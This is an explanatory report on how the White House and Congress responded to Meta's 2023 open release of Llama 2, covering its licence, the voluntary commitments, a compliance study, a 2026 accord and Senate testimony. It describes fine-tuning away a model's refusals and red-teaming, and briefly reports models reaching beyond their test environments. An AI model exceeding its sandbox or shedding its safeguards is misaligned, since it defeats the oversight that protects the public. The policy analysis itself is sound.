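# How the United States Government Responded to Llama 2 in 2023

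## What Llama 2 was and where Washington stood in July 2023

Llama 2 is a family of large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released it on 18 July 2023 and let anyone who accepted its licence download the models and run them on their own machines. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its leading model, GPT-4, on servers it controlled, and users reached it through a website or a programming interface. No American law required Meta to ask permission, test the models or tell the government before publishing them. By the end of October 2023, responses from the White House and Congress included company pledges, Senate hearings, a proposal to license AI developers and an executive order.

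### The release

Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes and released three, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a model with more of them is usually more capable and costs more to run. Meta held back the fourth size, with 34 billion. According to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper published with the models, Meta had not had time to red-team this model sufficiently, which means testing it by trying to make it produce harmful output.

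Each size came in two versions, a base model and a chat model. The base model only continues text, so a user who types the opening of a recipe gets more recipe. Meta made the chat model by training the base model further, first on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements about which answers were better. Both stages included safety material, which taught the model to refuse some requests. When a tester requested a scam email asking for $10,000, an early version wrote it and the later version declined.

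More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Touvron and colleagues report that, for the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate at which testers found prompts that drew rule-breaking answers fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. All of this work targeted output in English. The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The paper's red-teaming section covers those results in one sentence, without numbers, calling the findings "marginal" and saying that Meta had mitigated them.

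These results reveal little about the base models, which Meta released on the same day. On ToxiGen, a test of how often a model writes hateful text about minority groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic output 24.6 percent of the time and the chat model 0.01 percent. The safety training plainly worked on this measure, but anyone could also download the base model, which had not received it. Touvron and colleagues told users of the base models to be "particularly cautious".

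Llama 2 was a strong model for its time but not at the frontier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68.9, compared with 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 86.4 for GPT-4. On a test of writing short computer programs, it scored 29.9, compared with 48.1 for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 for GPT-4.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gave users a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models, including in commercial products. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its sole discretion. The count applied to the calendar month before the release, which Fortune (2023) noted was June, so a company that passed 700 million later kept its rights. The clause could have applied to only a handful of very large firms. Licensees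 also agreed not to use Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model.

They also agreed to Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids using the models for terrorism, child exploitation, malware, military and weapons work, operating critical infrastructure, fraud, disinformation and passing off their output as human writing. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke these terms, and that person then had to delete the models. Meta gave an email address for reporting violations. It had to rely on such reports because it could not see what people did with the models on their own computers.

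### What it means to publish the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Weights are "open" when the public may download them, whether or not the developer also releases the training data or code.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that later studied open weights on President Biden's orders, describes the control a developer loses once a model's weights are public. The developer can no longer withdraw the model. It can ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to take the files down, but people who already have them can share them by other routes. It can no longer moderate use, because it has no accounts to suspend and no questions to inspect. It also cannot keep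 its safeguards in place, because someone who wants a chat model to stop refusing requests can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples, and then share the result. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, which took Meta about 1.7 million hours of processor time for the 70-billion-parameter base model.

The contrast between open and closed models has limits. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, and some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards too. Large models often run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to work than it is against a file on a laptop. NTIA still judged that open models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. It also counted local use as a benefit, because a hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending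 its data to the developer.

Meta (2023) argued in its announcement that openness made the models safer because outside developers and researchers would stress-test them and fix problems quickly "as a community". The argument is sound for finding flaws, but fixing them is harder because a corrected version protects only the people who choose to install it, and someone who wants the flaw can keep the old file. Much of the disagreement in Washington was over how to weigh the benefit of finding flaws against the difficulty of fixing them.

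Meta called Llama 2 "open source", a phrase most people in Washington used loosely for any model with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, objected. That definition bars licences from discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argues that Meta's licence breaches it by excluding some companies through the 700-million-user clause and some purposes through the use policy. The licence's text makes this hard to dispute. The distinction matters more for clarity than for safety, because a model released under a fully open-source licence would be just as impossible to recall. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) accordingly defines an open model by the broad availability of its weights.

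The government's responses repeatedly refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, the largest Llama 2 model took about 8 × 10²³ operations. Officials use training compute as a rough stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with the internet, closed models and other tools. If a model writes a convincing begging letter for a swindler who could have written one himself, the marginal risk is whatever the model adds in speed, volume or quality. Whether a release adds risk can depend on what it is compared with. Llama 2 was less capable than GPT-4, but an altered Llama 2 might help a wrongdoer more than GPT-4 with its refusals working.

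NTIA later built its study around this idea, but in July 2023 there was little evidence to apply it to. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

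### What the government could and could not do

Two senators had challenged Meta over open weights before it released Llama 2. In February 2023 Meta offered an earlier model, LLaMA, to researchers it approved, and within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter, published by Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they wrote that Meta appeared to have made no "meaningful risk assessment". They asked Meta to answer questions by 15 June, including whether it had any policy on when a model should not be public.

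Llama 2 came out 33 days after the deadline in the senators' letter, and this time researchers did not need approval to get it. The letter had no power to stop the release.

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to obtain a licence, test a model for dangerous abilities or notify the government before release. The nearest thing to a federal standard was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January 2023. It offers organisations a method for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance, so Meta did not have to follow any of it.

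General law still applied. A person who used Llama 2 to commit fraud was guilty of fraud, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, could act against a company that deceived its customers. Meta was already under a consent decree with the commission, as Blumenthal and Hawley reminded Zuckerberg. But these powers mostly apply after someone has done harm or broken a promise, and they did not let any official decide whether Meta should publish the weights.

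Export controls were the one body of law that might have applied to Llama 2 before its release. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive software or technology abroad, and posting a file on a public website makes it available worldwide. But under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified software counts as "published" and falls outside the export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to meet that condition. The exceptions are certain encryption software and files for making firearms.

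That is the text as of August 2026. Since Llama 2 came out, the government has amended the section once, in April 2024. The 2024 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations has a shorter list of weapons in the firearms exception but the same wording on encryption, which suggests that the amendment dealt with guns and did not change the rule for ordinary software.

Llama 2 did not fit the definition perfectly. On Hugging Face, downloaders had to share contact details with Meta, and anyone who passed the models on had to include the licence and a copyright notice. Licensees also had to obey trade laws. On a strict reading, some of those terms could count as restrictions on further dissemination.

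The department's later conduct suggests otherwise. In January 2025 its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted open ones. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the exemption as consistent with its "general practice". Lawyers in the National Law Review traced the exemption to the rule on published software. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, but the passage is still good evidence of how officials had read the older rule. The AI export controls that Washington was tightening in 2023 covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. In practice, Meta could post its weights publicly without an export licence.

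Officials who disliked the release or wanted to know more about it could only try persuasion, question Meta publicly, propose new laws, or rely on what the president could order under existing statutes. They did all four within fifteen weeks.

### The responses, July to October 2023

- **21 July:** Meta and six other AI companies make eight voluntary commitments to the White House.
- **25 July:** The Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley holds a hearing on AI regulation.
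- **8 September:** Blumenthal and Hawley publish a framework for a law that would license developers of advanced AI models.
- **13 September:** Senators meet technology executives, Zuckerberg among them, in a closed forum on AI.
- **19 September:** The Senate Intelligence Committee holds a hearing on AI, with Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as a witness.
- **30 October:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which sets a reporting rule for very large models and orders a study of models with widely available weights.

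## The White House voluntary commitments of 21 July 2023

On 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, went to the White House to mark a set of AI safety promises that the company had just made. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI made the same promises. One of them was to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Meta's release of the Llama 2 weights did not conflict with this promise, which covered only weights that a company kept private and only models more powerful than any then on the market.

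Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, but not Meta's, according to the White House's July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Meta joined those companies in making the July commitments. In a statement published in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, Clegg called the commitments "an important first step in ensuring responsible guardrails are established for AI" and a model for other governments. He also said technology companies should be open about how their systems work and should collaborate with government, universities and civil society. He did not mention Llama 2 or the release of weights.

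The full text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In brief, the companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts, for risks such as weapons, hacking and bias.
2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect proprietary and unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders.
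4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on their models' abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

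The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### What Meta promised about weights

The third commitment was about theft and leaks. Its text mentions insider threats several times, meaning the risk that an employee or someone else with legitimate access will copy the weights or pass them on. According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the head of the National Security Agency and the American ambassador for cyberspace had both warned that adversaries such as China might steal leading companies' models. The government had already briefed AI developers on protecting themselves.

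Under this commitment the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shortens this to treating "model weights as core intellectual property". Omitting "unreleased" makes a large difference to Meta, because it had released Llama 2's weights on 18 July. The weights were still arguably proprietary, since Meta owned Llama 2 and licensed it to users.

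The companies also agreed to give access to unreleased model weights only to people whose jobs required it. This rule suits a company that keeps its models on its own servers better than it suits the way Meta had shared LLaMA with outside researchers in February, before the leak. The White House did not define "unreleased", so it is unclear whether a model shared with selected researchers would have counted. If it did, Meta would have had to argue that academics at other institutions needed the weights for their jobs.

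The companies also committed to a "robust insider threat detection program" that matched the protection they gave their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. How much each company had promised therefore depended on how carefully it guarded its own secrets. Finally, the companies agreed to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". The White House set no technical standard for such an environment. It presumably used "unsanctioned" to mean not approved by the company, which would exclude Meta's decision to publish Llama 2.

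According to the White House fact sheet, the companies agreed that it was vital for weights to "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Nothing else in the fact sheet, and nothing in the full text of the commitments, addresses when a company may release weights.

### Which models the commitments covered

Five of the eight commitments are worded to cover models or systems "in scope": those on red-teaming, weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarking and public reporting. The White House defined the models in scope as those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave five examples of that frontier: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. The list did not include Llama 2 or any model from Microsoft or Inflection.

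Llama 2 was out of scope because the definition covered only models more powerful than any already released. Llama 2 had already been released, and it trailed GPT-4 by a wide margin. Its absence from the White House's list of models is not conclusive, because the list only gave examples.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, a later Llama model would come into scope once it outperformed GPT-4 and the others on the list. If the frontier moved with each new release, Meta could improve its models for years without training one in scope, as long as another company always stayed ahead. The examples favour the fixed date, because all of them were on the market in July 2023, but "currently released models" could also refer to when a company releases its next model. The White House did not explain which it meant, or who would decide whether one model was "overall" more powerful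 than another.

Three cases show what these definitions meant for Meta in practice.

The weights commitment did not apply to Llama 2, which was out of scope and had already been released. Meta had held back the 34-billion-parameter version, so its weights were still unreleased when Clegg went to the White House. But that version was smaller than the 70-billion-parameter model and less capable than GPT-4, so it was also out of scope.

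If Meta had trained a successor to Llama 2 that was stronger than GPT-4, and an employee had copied the weights before release, this would have been the situation the commitment was written for. The theft alone would not prove that Meta had broken its word, because Meta had promised to take precautions, not to prevent every theft. An investigator would have to ask who had access to the weights, whether they needed it, whether Meta had a programme for detecting insider threats, and how that programme compared with the protection of Meta's other secrets. Most of this information would have been available only to Meta.

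If Meta had chosen to release the weights of a stronger successor to Llama 2, it would have had to protect them until it published them. It would also have had to red-team the model with outside experts. The tests would have covered whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, whether it could copy itself, and what effects connecting it to other tools would have. Meta would then have had to publish its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, though it could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if it judged disclosure irresponsible. After that it could have released the weights. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect a decision to release. For example, the companies had not promised to brief senior managers before that decision or to let outside experts test the final version of a model.

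Meta had already done some of this for Llama 2, although its technical paper gave no numbers for the weapons tests. If Llama 2 had been in scope, the commitments might have led Meta to publish a fuller paper, but they would not have stopped it from releasing the weights.

### Two ways to read the weights commitment

The commitment can be read as only about protecting weights from theft, leaving companies free to publish them whenever they chose. The full text supports this reading, because every duty in it concerns weights that a company is trying to keep private, and the only releases it is meant to prevent are unsanctioned.

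Ee and O'Brien came close to this reading, but they did not claim that the companies had won a right to publish. They wrote that open-sourcing "remains an open question" for the seven and listed it among the announcement's most notable omissions. They attributed the omission to a lack of consensus, since Meta had chosen to release some of its most advanced models for download and most of the other companies were reluctant to do so. Meta and OpenAI could both sign wording that dealt only with theft.

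On the other reading, a company had to weigh the security risks before it published any weights. The White House fact sheet supports this reading, since it records the companies' agreement that weights should be released only "when security risks are considered". Ee and O'Brien quoted the earlier part of the sentence, "only when intended", but left this part out, which makes the commitment look less demanding than it was. A company that intentionally published weights without considering security would have met the first condition but not the second.

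Of the parties on record, only the White House used wording that supports a duty to consider security. It did not explain in its fact sheet what a company should consider, how thoroughly, or what level of risk should lead it to keep the weights private. Clegg's statement supports neither reading. Meta's later releases of Llama models are compatible with both, because a company can consider a risk and decide to accept it.

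The reading that covers only theft fits the full text better, and the full text sets out the companies' commitments in detail. But the fact sheet was also an official account of what the companies had agreed to, and it did not limit itself to frontier models. It can reasonably be read as a modest promise to consider security before releasing weights. Meta could have cited the red-teaming of Llama 2 as evidence that it had done this. A critic who objected that the base models had received no safety training could have replied that Meta had considered the wrong risks, but the White House had set no standard for proving it.

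### Enforcement and the second round

No company faced a penalty for breaking the commitments. The White House did not create a body to monitor them or ask the companies for regular progress reports. In the fact sheet, the administration promised to keep pressing the companies about their duties and to act firmly to protect the public, but it did not tie that action to any particular breach. The Federal Trade Commission could conceivably pursue a company for deception if it made a public promise it never meant to keep. But it would be difficult to prove that Meta had failed to "invest in" security or that its environment was not "appropriately" secure.

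The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing AI's risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Senator Blumenthal and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio criticised the commitments at a Senate hearing four days after the announcement, and Senator Mark Warner asked the administration to widen them.

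Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

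The September companies signed a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). It kept the weights commitment word for word but extended the scope to include models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". A company well behind OpenAI could have signed the July text without promising to red-team its next model or protect its weights, but the September text covered that model if it was more powerful than the company's last one.

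The new definition would have covered any successor from Meta that was better than Llama 2, whatever OpenAI had released in the meantime. But Meta had signed in July, and neither document states whether the new scope also applied to the first seven companies. The revision was less strict in some respects. Companies now had to attend to the listed red-teaming risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new passage recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. The September text also omitted the sentence about considering security risks before releasing weights.

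### Whether the companies kept their word

In the most detailed check on the commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They did not count leaks or press reports.

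Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They gave the same score in 363 of 480 cases, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues blamed much of it on the vagueness of the commitments. For example, it is unclear what a company must do to "advance" privacy. Where an indicator depended on a particular model, they used each company's flagship at the end of 2024, which for Meta was Llama 3.3. The scores are therefore evidence about Meta's later conduct, not about the release of Llama 2.

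The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 67 percent, which put it level with Amazon in fifth place. Its results varied a good deal between commitments:

| Commitment | Meta | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 0% | 23% |
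| Third-party reporting of flaws | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% |

Meta scored above average on everything except model weights, where it scored zero on three indicators. Wang and colleagues found no specific indication that Meta applied security practices to the weights of its Llama models. They also found that Meta had said it intended to set up insider threat detection but had given no evidence of doing so. They gave the same explanation for the indicator on limiting access to weights, although it does not really address access.

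The paper gives two industry averages for weight security, 17 percent in its abstract and 23 percent in its results. The difference comes from Palantir, which appears in a list of eleven companies scoring zero but has full marks in the detailed table. The average is 17 percent if Palantir scored zero and 23 percent if it scored 100, in which case only ten companies scored zero. Meta scored zero either way, and weight security was the lowest-scoring commitment across the industry.

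Meta's zero means that an outsider could not tell, almost eighteen months after Meta signed, whether it had kept its promise to protect its weights. Meta may have protected them without publishing how. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models but not their security arrangements, which they may have good reasons to keep private. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but also observed that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so some disclosure was evidently possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67 percent.

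The indicators came from the text about unreleased weights, and Wang and colleagues did not deduct points for open release, so the zero does not mean that Meta broke the commitment by publishing Llama models. The weight-security indicators are still an awkward fit for Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had made available for download. Security practices could have mattered only before its release or for later models.

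Meta also lost several other points relevant to a company that publishes weights. Wang and colleagues found that Meta had red-teamed for various dangers, but found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Llama 3.3's model card, a short document describing the model and its tests, reported evaluations of cybersecurity, child safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It described Meta's adversarial testing methods but did not disclose the results. Such results are especially useful for an open model, because the public can judge the decision to release it only by what the developer knew beforehand.

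On information sharing, Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had launched the forum five days after the White House announcement, and Ee and O'Brien noted Meta's absence. Meta joined in May 2024. Meta had also said it met this commitment by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They found no evidence that Meta had a channel for giving the government non-public information about its models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met that indicator, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested advanced models.

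It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for the eight that signed in September. The extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suggested that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some of Meta's 67 percent would reflect things it would have done anyway. FedScoop reported that a White House official had told reporters in 2023 that the commitments would change the status quo for companies "in some cases", but the study could not identify which ones. An earlier check, by Melissa Heikkilä for MIT Technology Review in 2024, had similar limits. She asked the original seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming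 and watermarking and less evidence on information sharing and public reporting.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The commitments remained in place after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a new voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI also signed. All of these companies except xAI had joined the 2023 commitments in one of the first two rounds.

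The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main provisions. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and deployment for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
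- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work

None of the provisions quoted there mentions model weights, whether their theft or their deliberate release. In that respect the reported terms are narrower than the 2023 commitments, in which the companies promised to protect unreleased weights. The emphasis on unintended hacking reflects more recent events. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

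The 2026 accord provides for stronger checks on the companies than the 2023 commitments did. In 2023 the companies promised to use outside experts in red-teaming, but nobody had to examine whether they kept their other promises. The 2026 signatories agreed to an outside assessment of their controls and to oversight by their boards. This addresses part of Wang and colleagues' complaint about the earlier commitments, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The provisions that The Western Journal quotes do not include a promise to publish the auditors' findings.

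The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Biden administration had described the 2023 commitments as a step towards binding rules, whereas the 2026 signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn their measures into law as the technology develops. Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step". Meta will find it difficult to keep the promise to monitor during deployment for any model whose weights it publishes.

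## The Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing of 25 July 2023

Four days after Meta signed the White House commitments, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology held a hearing on how to regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted to prepare laws that the government could enforce. Near the end he criticised Meta's handling of its Llama models and asked the witnesses about open-source AI. All three worried about companies publishing the weights of powerful models. They mostly warned about future models, though, and none called Llama 2 dangerous.

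The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how people can keep control of AI. The official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists no witness from Meta, so the company had no one there to explain the release or answer Blumenthal.

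Amodei had a commercial interest in the subject because Anthropic competed with Meta and kept its models on its own servers. Under questioning from Josh Hawley, he confirmed that Google, another of Meta's competitors, owned at least about 10 percent of Anthropic. Rules that made open release harder would probably have helped both Anthropic and Google. This commercial interest is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not make them wrong.

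### Blumenthal's criticism of Meta

Blumenthal said that open source could be "an extraordinary resource" before giving an example of its abuse. People had made a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, specifically for creating sexual material without the consent of those shown. This was the only actual misuse of an open model that anyone described in the exchange, and it did not involve a language model.

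Blumenthal then reminded the witnesses that he and Hawley had written to Meta about LLaMA, the earlier model, which had leaked. He said Meta had released that model with "not much consideration of risk". He said Llama 2 had "more documentation of its safety work", but that Meta's business decisions "may have been driving its agenda".

His criticism of LLaMA was a little too sweeping. Meta had tried to limit the model to approved researchers, which suggests it saw some risk in wider access. He was right that Meta had documented its safety work more fully on Llama 2 than on LLaMA.

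Blumenthal offered no evidence for his remark about business decisions. The licence gives it some support, since Meta required its largest rivals to ask permission and barred licensees from using Llama 2 to improve competing language models. But a company can release a product for commercial reasons and still test it properly. To show that Meta had put business before safety, Blumenthal would have needed an example of the company cutting a test short or ignoring a bad result. The one relevant decision on record suggests the opposite, because Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model when it ran out of time to red-team it.

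### Bengio's case for defining "dangerous"

Bengio had raised the subject much earlier, in answer to a question about elections. He said that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but once a company had made it public, someone else could cheaply adapt it to a task such as trolling. He told the senators that he did not know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio proposed that an immediate step would be to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought government could achieve this because so few companies could train them.

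Bengio's later answer was more limited. He said that a public release reaches everyone, including people who want to do harm. As models improve, those people need less expertise in weapons or hacking, and they do not need much computing power. Releasing a dangerous model therefore meant "opening the door to all the bad actors". But Bengio, who said he had supported open source throughout his career, thought that only a tiny minority of open-source code was dangerous. The companies that had signed the White House commitments probably disagreed about which systems belonged in that minority. So he wanted government to define which systems were dangerous, keep the definition up to date and make sure that future models were carefully evaluated against it before release.

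The argument works for any model that really is dangerous, but Bengio did not define which models are. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) proposes that only licensed people and organisations should have access to advanced models "beyond a critical threshold of competency". It also proposes a register of models trained with more than a specified amount of computing power. It gives no figure for either threshold, so it is impossible to say whether Llama 2 would have exceeded either one. His earlier suggestion would have stopped Meta from releasing a large successor, whether or not anyone had found it dangerous.

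A definition would also need tests to go with it. Amodei told the senators that regulation would be a "rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risks. He said the science of testing AI was in its infancy and wanted Congress to fund work on it, led by the standards agency NIST.

Bengio was also concerned about universities. They usually could not afford to train the largest models, but a wealthy wrongdoer might use their published code to do so. He suggested that universities set up ethics boards for AI research, as they had for biology and medicine.

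### Amodei on losing control of a released model

Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view and wanted to be precise about his own. Taken together with his opening statement, his argument was roughly this:

1. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it. If it finds misuse, it can change the model or revoke someone's access.
2. A developer that has released the weights can do none of these things.
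3. Testing before release is unreliable, because it is hard to discover all of a model's bad behaviour without first deploying it widely.
4. Models were improving quickly, and within a few years the most advanced ones might help people make biological weapons.

He concluded that open models were on "a very dangerous path" as they grew. He also objected to calling them open source, a term he associated with small developers who improve their work quickly. In his view, a company that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and then released it should have different obligations. He did not rule out open release altogether. He thought there might be ways to make a released model's safeguards harder to remove, and he wanted advocates of open release to solve that problem.

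Amodei was right about what a developer gives up, and the loss is more serious because testing is unreliable. A company that discovers a dangerous ability a month after launch can still act if the model is on its own servers. Anthropic had recently been in a similar position. According to Amodei, a six-month study with biosecurity experts had shown that AI systems could help with some difficult steps in making biological weapons, and Anthropic had then retrained its model and added systems to detect attempts to misuse it.

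The argument is weaker as a comparison between open and closed models, because a closed model's safeguards can also fail. Bengio and Russell both cited an experiment in which chatbots gave MIT students advice about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Bengio named GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model. The experiment is good evidence that refusals were unreliable, but weak evidence about open models in particular. OpenAI could at least respond by changing GPT-4. Amodei also acknowledged, in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), that instead of using open models, wrongdoers could build their own AI or steal a company's.

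Losing control of a model matters only to the extent that someone can do harm with it. Amodei said that for the open models released so far, "the risks are relatively limited", and that he was not sure he objected to them. He did not name Llama 2, but it had been available for a week. He made a partial exception for misinformation, which he considered a present danger. His "very dangerous path" remark was about where larger open models might lead. Blumenthal's office later quoted it in a press release, and anyone who read the remark alone could easily have taken it as a judgement on Llama 2.

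His written recommendations also did not include a specific rule on open weights. He listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way for trained models to reach the wrong people, but his remedy was better cybersecurity, which would not have affected a company that chose to publish its model's weights. He separately proposed compulsory testing, which would have affected such a company because a new model would have had to pass safety tests before the public or customers could use it.

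### The forecast of biological risk

Amodei testified that some steps in making biological weapons required specialist knowledge that people could not find in textbooks or through Google. Anthropic's study had found that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some of this knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the recent rate of progress, he estimated a substantial risk that AI systems would supply all of it in two to three years.

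His wording of the forecast varied. In the written testimony he made it conditional on developers failing to introduce suitable safeguards, but he left out that condition in his opening statement. Later he described the biological risks as "likely" to arrive in two to three years, which is a stronger claim than saying there is a substantial risk. At the end he told Hawley to concentrate on 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024, and warned that the country would have "a really bad time" if it had no restraints in place.

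Amodei described the results of the study behind the forecast only in general terms, so the senators could not check it from his testimony. He offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one and said that officials already briefed had found the results disquieting. There may have been good security reasons for withholding the details, but the public had only a company's summary of its own research and an extrapolation from it. Researchers later investigated part of the question more directly by testing whether AI helped novices in a laboratory.

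Anthropic's later decisions about its own models offer another check. The company sorts models by the protections they need. It released all its models before May 2025 under a baseline called AI Safety Level 2, which includes training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Level 3 adds stronger protection against theft of the weights and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's rules require Level 3 when a model reaches a set threshold of ability, or when Anthropic cannot establish that the model is far enough below that threshold.

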